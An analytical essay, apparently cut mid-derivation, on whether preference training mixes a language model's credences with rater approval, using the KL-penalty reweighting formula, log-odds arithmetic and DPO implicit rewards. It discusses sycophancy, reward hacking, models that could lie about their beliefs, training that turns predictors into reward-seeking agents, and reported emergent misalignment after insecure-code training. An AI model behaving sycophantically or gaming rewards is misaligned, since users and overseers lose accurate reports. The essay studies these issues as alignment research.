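# Conditioning on human approval: does preference training mix what a language model holds true with what raters want to hear?

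## Language models, preference training and what could count as a belief

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually turn one into a chat assistant in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people. During post-training, developers adjust the model to make its responses more useful. Post-training often includes preference training, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. A *base model* is a model after pretraining and before any preference training. A *tuned model* is the same model after post-training that includes preference training.

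Pretraining and preference training adjust the same probabilities, the first towards text that is likely to come next and the second towards text that people approve of. Suppose a user has bought a herbal supplement for memory, hopes it works, and asks an assistant whether it does. If the tuned model gives "yes" a high probability, that probability might reflect evidence about the supplement, people's enjoyment of hopeful answers, or both. To ask which, one first needs to know what the probability meant before preference training.

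### Predicting text as Bayesian reasoning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very little. In symbols, the model estimates

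$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

The probability of a whole text is the product of these one-step probabilities, so a next-token predictor also assigns a probability to any complete answer.

What makes the task hard is that text comes from many kinds of source, and usually no label names the source. The essay *the geometry of nonergodic composition* gives several continuations of a single opening, each of which reveals something about where it came from (a Reddit user, an instruction manual). A good predictor therefore has to work out from the words so far what sort of document it is dealing with. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call the hidden explanation a "concept" and write the ideal prediction as

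$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The first factor is what one would expect next if a given hidden explanation were true. The second is a Bayesian posterior, which is how plausible that explanation is given the prompt. Statisticians call the weighted average over all the explanations a *posterior predictive*, meaning the probabilities a Bayesian reasoner gives to the next observations. In Xie and colleagues' example, the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". The first two lines make it plausible that nationality follows name, and GPT-3, a base model from 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish".

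Pretraining could produce something like this because it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) restates the standard proof that the posterior predictive is the only predictor that minimises this penalty on average, whatever the design of the network. It also tests whether small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) come close to it. In one task, each sequence followed a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols. After seeing some of the pairs, an ideal reasoner spreads its forecast evenly over the partners still unused. With about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible pairings, the networks could not have memorised the answers. The uncertainty in the networks' forecasts matched the exact Bayesian value to within roughly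 a thousandth of a bit.

Natural language is much messier, and nobody can write down its exact posterior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that the equivalence holds in an idealised limit that trained networks only approximate. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found some large departures from it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their test uses data whose order carries no information, such as patient outcomes in a drug trial. A Bayesian who simulates further patients from her own forecast learns nothing from them, so her forecast should stay the same on average. Falck and colleagues ran versions of this test on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with simple synthetic data. The property held over short runs, but the forecasts drifted over longer ones. These models are now old and the data were artificial, so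 we can infer little from the result about the size of the error in current systems. It is still a good reason to treat the posterior predictive as the target of pretraining, and to leave open how close any particular model gets to it.

### From the probability of a text to a credence

Even if a base model matches its training target exactly, its probabilities are still about text. A *credence* is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a claim is true, and a claim is not the same as a string of words.

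Some invented numbers show how far the two can come apart. Let 60 per cent of the documents that answer a question about the memory supplement be sellers' pages and 40 per cent be reviews of clinical trials. Sellers answer "yes" 95 per cent of the time and reviewers 10 per cent. With no clue about which kind of document it faces, the ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61.$$

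This is a perfect forecast of text, but it doesn't mean that the supplement has a 61 per cent chance of improving memory. If the prompt opens like a medical journal, the model gives more weight to the reviewers and the probability of "yes" falls towards 0.10, although nothing about the supplement has changed. The truth has some influence on the text, because the reviewers' answers presumably depend on it. But people also write advertisements, honest mistakes, fiction and jokes, and a model of text has to predict those too.

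A sentence's probability also depends on its wording, which makes it harder to infer what a model holds true. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, studied 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that raw probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are unrelated. Comparing sentences with nearly the same meaning is more informative. If raw probability is a poor guide even to grammar, it is unlikely to separate truths from falsehoods, and a clumsily worded truth may well be less probable than a familiar falsehood.

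One remedy is to hold the question fixed and compare the answers. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "yeah", "sure"), which gives $as(p)$, and of all the ways of disagreeing, which gives $ds(p)$. The model's credence in *p* is then

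$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If agreement gets 0.36, disagreement 0.24 and evasive answers the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.60. This ratio corrects for synonyms and evasions but not for the sellers' pages, so for a base model it may still measure how people tend to answer the question. Hofweber and colleagues also note that the method captures only "revealed" belief and would fail on a model able to lie.

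Hofweber and colleagues doubt that base models have beliefs. A belief is defective simply for being false, they argue, whereas a base model's internal states are defective only if they lead to bad predictions of text. Even an accurate internal model of the world would count as correct only because it helped with prediction. On their view, fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states and so turn them into beliefs, though they concede that human raters can reward only what the raters themselves take to be true. This complicates the simplest version of the worry about preference training, in which a base model starts with credences about what is true and training on approval distorts them. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the base model may have had no beliefs to distort. One can set the dispute aside for now by using "credence" in a weaker sense,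 to mean whatever number best sums up how strongly the information in the model supports a claim.

### Reports

A *report* is what a model says about a claim, whatever its credence. People's reports usually match their credences. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, since to assert something is to present oneself as believing it. A pupil can read the same sentence aloud from a worksheet without asserting it. A base model continuing a seller's page seems more like that pupil, whereas a tuned assistant answers in its own voice, and its users naturally take the answer as an assertion.

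In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models recognize this difference. The models accepted Moore's kind of sentence more often when told that the speaker was reading aloud than when she asserted it. The average gap was 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 points without. However, the models' judgments about what a speaker must have in mind did not match their own choices about what to say. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. A model may therefore have learned the rule that assertions express beliefs without following it in its own assertions.

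A probability that a model states in its answer is also a report. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes this number from the probability the model gives to a continuation. If the assistant writes "I am 80 per cent sure that it works", 0.80 need not appear anywhere in its token probabilities. Either number can have good or bad *calibration*, the match between stated or implied probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. With good calibration, about 70 per cent of the claims given a probability of 0.7 are true. The two numbers can differ in calibration after preference training.

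### How preference training works

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a good answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used such preferences to change the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, and after 5,000 such choices people preferred the tuned model's text to the original's 86 per cent of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT.

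The researchers first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate responses that hired contractors had written. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, marking which response in each pair the labeler preferred, and used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores how much raters would like a response.

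The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices that raters made as probable as possible. Suppose a hopeful answer about the supplement scores 1.5 and a cautious one 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer the hopeful answer 73 per cent of the time. Adding ten points to both scores would leave this prediction unchanged. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other, which matters later because credences also have log-odds. In *Lecture 2* of his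 course on preference training, Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

It is strange to treat a score of this kind as a measure of quality, let alone of truth. The winning answer in a comparison is often only the better of those offered, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, and all of them may be wrong. The score also combines honesty, helpfulness, tone, length and the rater's taste into one number, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, considers impossible to get entirely right. Raters also disagree with each other. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

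In the last step, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this can go badly wrong. Ziegler and colleagues expected unconstrained training to produce incoherent text, and a reward model is unreliable on responses unlike the ones it learned from. So developers subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost on moving the tuned model's distribution $\pi$ away from the base model's, and maximise

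$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the tuned model's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. A large β keeps the tuned model close to home, and a small β lets it chase the score. (Ouyang and colleagues measured the distance from their model after the imitation step, so "base" needs some care in practice.) Post-training now also draws on judgments by other AI models and on automatic checks, for instance of whether a mathematical answer is correct.

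A response receives *approval* when a rater, or a reward model standing in for raters, judges it good. Approval can favour the truth. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to consider truthfulness, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Approval can also favour *sycophancy*, which is endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy often increases after preference training, and one suspected cause is that reward models learn a heuristic that agreement is good. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes preference training in general as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

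### The thesis and three possible answers

In the earlier supplement example, suppose that the base model can fairly be read as having a credence of 0.3 that the supplement improves memory, and that raters prefer the encouraging answer. Training then raises the probability of "yes", perhaps to 0.6. The thesis is that the new number combines how well the claim is supported with how welcome it is. In the ideal case, training reweights the base probabilities by exactly $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. If the thesis is right, reading the 0.6 as a credence treats the raters' preference as evidence that the supplement improves memory.

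It doesn't follow that the model has formed any new beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty because measuring honesty requires comparing a model's outputs with its beliefs, and they saw no way to infer those beliefs.

The credence itself may have risen, so that the tuned model treats the supplement as more likely to work wherever the question matters, including in tasks where nobody is hoping for a particular answer. Or the credence may still be 0.3 and only the report has changed, much as a shop assistant may praise a product he privately doubts. A third possibility is that preference training leaves the distinction between credence and report unclear, and nothing in the model's behaviour or internal workings settles which part of the 0.6 is belief and which is a habit of pleasing people.

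## How reward training adds approval to a model's log-odds

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the ideal reweighting by exp(reward/β) and show that Bayes' rule gives the same distribution when approval is the evidence. The formula applies to whole texts. For a single claim, it means that approval adds a fixed amount to the base model's log-odds.

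### Maximising reward with and without the penalty

Suppose the base model answers the question about the memory supplement "yes" with probability 0.20 and "no" with probability 0.80, and the reward model scores "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0. If training maximises only the average reward, moving probability from "no" to "yes" always raises it, so the best model always answers "yes". The same would be true if the reward advantage were only 0.01 or the base probability of "yes" were only 0.001, so the final answer doesn't depend on how well the pretraining text supported the claim.

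The model that maximises average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring possible text, or on the few that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since nobody wants a model that can write only one thing, however good. They also list earlier work in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where training on reward alone made text less fluent or less varied.

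Different models can also tie for the highest average reward. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers a reward of 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other. A model that always produces the same acceptable text then gets the same average reward as one that spreads its probability over all acceptable texts, so the objective doesn't favor either.

The KL penalty changes what counts as best. For a fixed prompt, the penalised objective is a sum over possible responses $y$:

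$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

Taking $-\beta$ outside and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its total $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

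The objective is now equal to

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ depends only on the base model, the rewards and β, so training can't change it and can improve the objective only by bringing $\pi$ closer to $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the unique optimum is $\pi^*$, the *approval-conditioned distribution*.

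Calculus leads to the same result and perhaps gives a better feel for it. At the best point, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so the reward minus the marginal cost of the penalty must be the same for every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves that condition and gets

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

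In the supplement example with β = 0.5, the weight of "yes" is $0.20 \times e^{2} \approx 1.48$ and the weight of "no" is $0.80 \times e^{0} = 0.80$. Dividing by their total of 2.28 gives "yes" a probability of about 0.65, which scores 0.41. The unchanged base model scores 0.20, because its average reward is 0.20 and it has no penalty. Always answering "yes" would give a reward of 1, but the KL divergence would be $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, and subtracting half of that leaves a score just under the base model's 0.20.

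### Approval as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence given that possibility, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The formula for $\pi^*$ has this form, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ in place of the probability of the evidence.

To make that a real probability, one has to keep it from exceeding 1. Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive and set β to 1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) keeps β and shifts all the rewards so that the highest is 0, which makes no difference to the result because $Z$ absorbs the shift. Approval then has the probability

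$$P(\text{approval} \mid y) = e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta},$$

and Bayes' rule gives exactly $\pi^*(y)$ as the probability of $y$ given approval.

One could do this by hand by having the base model answer the supplement question 1,000 times, which would produce about 200 yeses and 800 noes. "Yes" has the top reward, so an imaginary judge approves every one. "No" scores 1 lower, so with β = 0.5 the judge approves each no with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, or about 108 of them. Yeses then make up 200 of the 308 approved answers, or 65 per cent. Korbak and colleagues note that developers sometimes do discard a deployed model's unacceptable samples in this way, and they describe fine-tuning and filtering as two ways to approximate the same target.

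The imaginary judge is a mathematical device, and its strictness is set by β rather than by real raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means that raters prefer "yes" with odds of $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.5, the judge is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to approve a "yes" as a "no". This is the square of the raters' odds, as if two independent judges with the raters' leaning had both approved. With β = 0.1, it would be as if ten had. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the strength of evidence is a fact about the world, and counting one witness ten times would be a mistake, but in preference training developers choose β, usually by trying several values to see which produces the best model.

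The training formula comes closest to ordinary conditioning when rewards are yes-or-no. Dymetman shows that if approved texts score 1 and all others 0, training adds 1/β to the log-odds that the model writes an approved text. As β shrinks towards zero, the trained model approaches the base model with unapproved texts removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. Without a penalty, all models that produce only approved texts score equally well, but a vanishingly small penalty selects the one closest to the base model. Dymetman also warns that the β needed for a given approval rate depends on the base model. To write approved texts 90 per cent of the time, a base model that already does so half the time needs a β of about 0.45, and one that does so a tenth of the time needs about 0.23.

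Korbak and colleagues take the Bayesian reading seriously enough to doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while methods that aim at a target distribution without maximising reward work well, so the penalty must be responsible for the success of reward training. Their derivation belongs to an approach called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as inferring them from the assumption that they succeed.

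But the formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) to the language-model literature, where researchers largely rediscovered it. The energies of gas molecules follow a distribution of this form without any weighing of evidence. So although the algebra shows that ideal preference training and conditioning on approval give the same numbers, it doesn't show that approval should count as evidence for the claims in a text.

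### The log-odds of a single claim

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.8 has log-odds of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.2 has the same number with a minus sign. Dividing the formula for "yes" by the formula for "no" cancels $Z$, and taking logarithms leaves

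$$\log \frac{\pi^*(\text{yes})}{\pi^*(\text{no})} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{no})} + \frac{r(\text{yes}) - r(\text{no})}{\beta}.$$

The tuned model's log-odds are the base model's log-odds plus the *approval term*, which here is the reward gap divided by β. For the supplement, the base log-odds are −1.39 and the approval term is 1/0.5 = 2. The sum is 0.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65, as before.

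Bayes' rule has the same additive form. A reasoner's new log-odds for a claim are her old log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An approval term of 2 therefore moves the answer as far as a clinical trial whose result is 7.4 times more probable if the supplement improves memory than if it doesn't. Someone who reads the tuned model's 0.65 as a credence is in effect treating the approval term as evidence of that strength.

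A given reward gap shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether it favours a true answer or a false one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the ratio formula to explain reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If two outputs are equally probable under the base model, the one with the higher reward becomes more probable after training, even if it is the worse output.

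Approval can't be separated from credence in the final number. Different base models and reward gaps lead to the same 0.65, here with β = 0.5 throughout:

| Base probability of "yes" | Reward gap in favour of "yes" | Approval term | Tuned probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.65 |

In the top row, the base model leaned against the claim and approval reversed that leaning. In the bottom row, the base model strongly favoured the claim and the raters preferred to hear the opposite. A user who sees only the tuned model can't tell these cases apart, however precisely she measures the 0.65, because for any base probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reward gap produces that result. She has one equation with two unknowns, even if she knows β. Asking about more claims doesn't help,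 since each claim adds its own base probability and approval term.

Each further round of training adds another approval term to the log-odds. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes post-training as a series of updates in which the posterior from each stage is the prior for the next. If every stage penalises distance from the model before it and reaches its ideal result, the approval terms add up. A total approval term of 2 could come from one strong round or four weak ones.

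### Why firmly held claims move less

How much an approval term changes a probability depends heavily on where the probability starts. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.999 to the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun, but raters prefer the denial, with an approval term of −2. The log-odds fall from 6.91 to 4.91, and the probability falls to about 0.993. The same approval term lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.55, and one of 0.5 to 0.12.

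A small approval term changes a probability $p$ by roughly $p(1-p)$ times the term. That factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. So if the thesis is right, approval should distort a model's answers most where the pretraining text is divided, which includes most of the questions people have reason to ask. Approval still has some effect when $p$ is near 0 or 1. In the example of the Earth and the Sun, it raises wrong answers from 1 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000.

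The protection this gives depends on β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tried values between 0.05 and 5 when they trained a model to write favourable film reviews. A reward gap of 1, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, is only a moderate preference. With β = 5, it adds just 0.2 to the log-odds, which would raise the supplement's "yes" from 0.20 to 0.23. With β = 0.1, it shifts the log-odds by 10, enough to lower a claim's probability from 0.999 to 0.04 if the raters dislike it. With β = 0.05, the shift is 20.

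GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They observe that at a β of 0.001, the ideal result is effectively a single answer. On this view, a weak penalty makes the collapsed model the correct solution, so collapse can happen even when training works as intended. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the reward objective itself, which the penalty only opposes.

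These calculations describe the ideal result, and real training may stop well short of it. Still, they show that how well a model's confidence protects a claim depends on the strength of the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that when two texts have equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. So if raters are indifferent between "yes" and "no", and each answer has only one wording, the tuned model gives the two answers the same odds as the base model did.

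### Claims that have many wordings

A model can say that the supplement works in thousands of ways, and raters will like some of them better than others. Let $A$ be all the responses that assert the claim and $D$ all those that deny it. After reweighting, the total weight of $A$ is its base probability multiplied by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the responses in it, and likewise for $D$. Hence

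$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(D)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(D)} + \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid A\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid D\right]}.$$

The second part is the general form of the approval term. It equals the reward gap divided by β when all the assertions share one reward and all the denials share another.

The approval term compares averages of $e^{r/\beta}$, which the best-liked wordings dominate, so it can change the odds even when "yes" and "no" answers have the same average reward. Suppose that half of the base model's "yes" answers are warm and well written and score 2, while the other half are curt and score 0. Every "no" answer is competent and scores 1, so the average reward is 1 for both. With β = 0.5, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 27.8 for "yes" and 7.4 for "no". The approval term is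 the logarithm of their ratio, about 1.32, and it raises the probability of "yes" from 0.20 to 0.48.

In this example, the raters needn't care whether the supplement works. They like warm writing, and the base model's warmest answers happen to be its yes answers. If warm and curt answers were equally common among the yes and no answers, and received the same scores in both groups, the preference for warmth would cancel out. So a preference for a certain tone, length or format can produce an approval term whenever the base model's assertions and denials differ in these features. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* expresses the general relationship as a covariance between a feature of the answers and their exponentiated reward.

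Disagreement or uncertainty about a single response has a similar effect. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* works out what happens if the reward of a response is itself uncertain and one conditions on approval all the same. The response is then treated as if its reward were

$$\tilde r = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right],$$

which is at least as high as its average reward. With β = 0.5, a response that is equally likely to deserve 0 or −2 counts as if it had scored about −0.34, although its average is −1. Conditioning on approval therefore favours responses that might be excellent over responses that are reliably middling. Training on the average score does not, so "conditioning on approval" and "maximising approval on average" can part ways as soon as the score is in doubt.

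Responses that neither assert nor deny the claim do not affect the ratio. If raters like "ask your doctor" best, training could make both "yes" and "no" rarer, but the odds between them would still depend only on their own base probabilities and rewards. The credence formula of Hofweber and colleagues counts only agreement and disagreement, so it fits the analysis better than the raw probability of "yes" does.

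### What access to the base model recovers

Someone who has both models can recover the approval term by subtracting the base model's log-odds from the tuned model's. If the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 and the tuned model gives it 0.65, the approval term is about 2. Multiplying it by a known β of 0.5 gives a reward gap of about 1.

Rafailov and colleagues made this subtraction the basis of a training method. They turned the formula for the ideal result round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the two models:

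$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt $x$. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another then depends only on the probabilities that the tuned and base models give those responses. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses this relation to fit the tuned model to raters' choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ is the model's *implicit reward*.

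The implicit reward recovers the original reward up to a constant for each prompt. In the supplement example, it is about 0.59 for "yes" and −0.41 for "no", while the actual scores were 1 and 0. Both numbers are too low by 0.41, which is $\beta \log Z$, so the gap between them is still exactly 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ only by such a constant lead to the same tuned model, so the implicit reward is enough to compare answers to the same question. However, we can't tell from the log ratios whether raters were more pleased with the answers about the supplement or with those to some other question. If β is unknown, we can still get the approval term, but not the reward gap that produced it.

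The log ratio exists whether or not anyone's approval produced it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, we can treat any model as the reward-tuned version of any other. They computed the reward that would turn a small version of Google's Gemma into a small version of Meta's Llama, for every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. "Freedom" ranked at the top and "Love" very near the bottom. But Meta did not make Llama by training Gemma, so this implicit reward only describes how the two models differ. We can call an implicit reward approval only if we already know that preference training caused the difference.

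The subtraction is also noisy. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a hundred million, the log ratio is about 9, even though neither model would ever write the token. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words connected with authority, and the weighted score identified those words better than the other measures they tried.

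Even where a reward model did cause the difference, it may have added more than the raters' preferences. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. Because the preference data were the same, these different rankings must come from the pretrained models. An approval term can therefore include some of a pretrained model's own leanings, which training then passes to the tuned model as if they were human preferences.

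The "base" model to subtract in the formula is the one the penalty refers to. For Rafailov and colleagues, as for Ouyang and colleagues, this is normally the model after the imitation step. Comparing the tuned model with that one isolates the effect of the preference stage. The original pretrained model is the wrong one to subtract because the difference would also include whatever the imitation stage changed, which might be the model's manner, its readiness to answer, or its answer about whether the claim is true.

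With the right model and a reliable log ratio, subtracting the approval term from a tuned model recovers the probabilities that the model gave to texts before preference training, not the probabilities that the texts are true. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They write that a good model should be aware of the misconception, but that no developer wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. A base model that predicts people's answers perfectly might well give the misconception a probability of 0.5, and the subtraction would restore that 0.5.

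The training objective contains only the reward and the distance from the base model, so truth can affect training only through one of those terms. Korbak notes that nothing in the objective explicitly rewards a model for uncertainty estimates that match how often it is wrong. He suggests that rewarding such estimates may require feedback on a whole distribution of responses, since the usual reward judges one response at a time.

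Removing the approval term can even move an answer further from the truth. In the sellers' pages example, the ideal predictor gave "yes" a probability of 0.61. Suppose the raters are pharmacologists who know the trials, and their preference for the cautious answer gives an approval term of −2. The tuned model then gives "yes" a probability of 0.17, much closer to the reviewers' 0.10. Subtracting the approval term returns the probability to 0.61, which reflects the influence of the people selling the supplement.

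## When preference training is and is not conditioning

Every calculation with the reweighting formula, including subtracting the approval term, assumes that training reaches its ideal result. Real training adjusts a network's weights in small steps and then stops, and the resulting network may not behave like a reweighted copy of the base model.

### Predictor or agent

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of what certain "cameras" will show. A camera here is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt conditions the predictor on having observed certain words. The paper's *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works similarly, so the tuned model is still a predictor but is conditioned on something like "raters approve of this text".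 The rival view is that training produces an agent, which chooses outputs for the reward they bring. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

A conditioned predictor and an agent might both answer "yes" to the supplement question 65 per cent of the time. The predictor's 0.65 is its forecast that an approved answer would be "yes", while the agent's 0.65 describes how it behaves, and the agent could have a much lower credence that the supplement works.

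Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training could turn a predictor into an agent. A base model has to predict people who pursue goals, so it probably contains some machinery for planning. Reward training might keep that machinery and discard much of the rest, because the model now has to produce only one helpful character. Alternatively, a tuned model has to store the condition in its weights instead of reading it from a prompt, and a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward might take up less room. Hubinger and colleagues think the conditioning hypothesis is more likely to hold if the outcome of training depends heavily on its starting point, because that starting point is a predictor. Mixing pretraining text into the reward training, or adding a KL penalty, should also make it more likely to hold.

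*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a version of the idea in which each training example is evidence about the character who is speaking. This version explains why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also start expressing a wish to harm people, but don't if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Writing insecure code suggests malice when nobody asked for it and obedience when someone did. This kind of conditioning changes the weight given to each hidden explanation, so it can affect answers to questions that never came up in training. The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict how training on one prompt will affect answers to others.

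Marks and colleagues nevertheless think the view that fine-tuning is conditioning is somewhat too strong. In one test, a user's message offers a dice problem if a coin lands heads and a request to plan a mass poisoning if it lands tails, then stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Pure prediction gives no reason to expect one result over the other, yet across 50 versions of the test, the model gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each result about 50 per cent.

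This looks a lot like desirability influencing a forecast. But the assistant's preferences may affect all the text the model writes, including the user's lines, without changing what it holds true about coins. In other respects, the tuned models still resemble base models. For example, when a request for a poem about cats had no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a computer file.

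### Training that stops early

A model with only two answers shows what happens on the way to the ideal result. Let $p$ be the current probability of "yes", $s$ its log-odds, $s_0$ the base model's log-odds and $\Delta r$ the reward gap in favour of "yes". Each small step up the penalised objective changes $s$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\left[\Delta r - \beta(s - s_0)\right].$$

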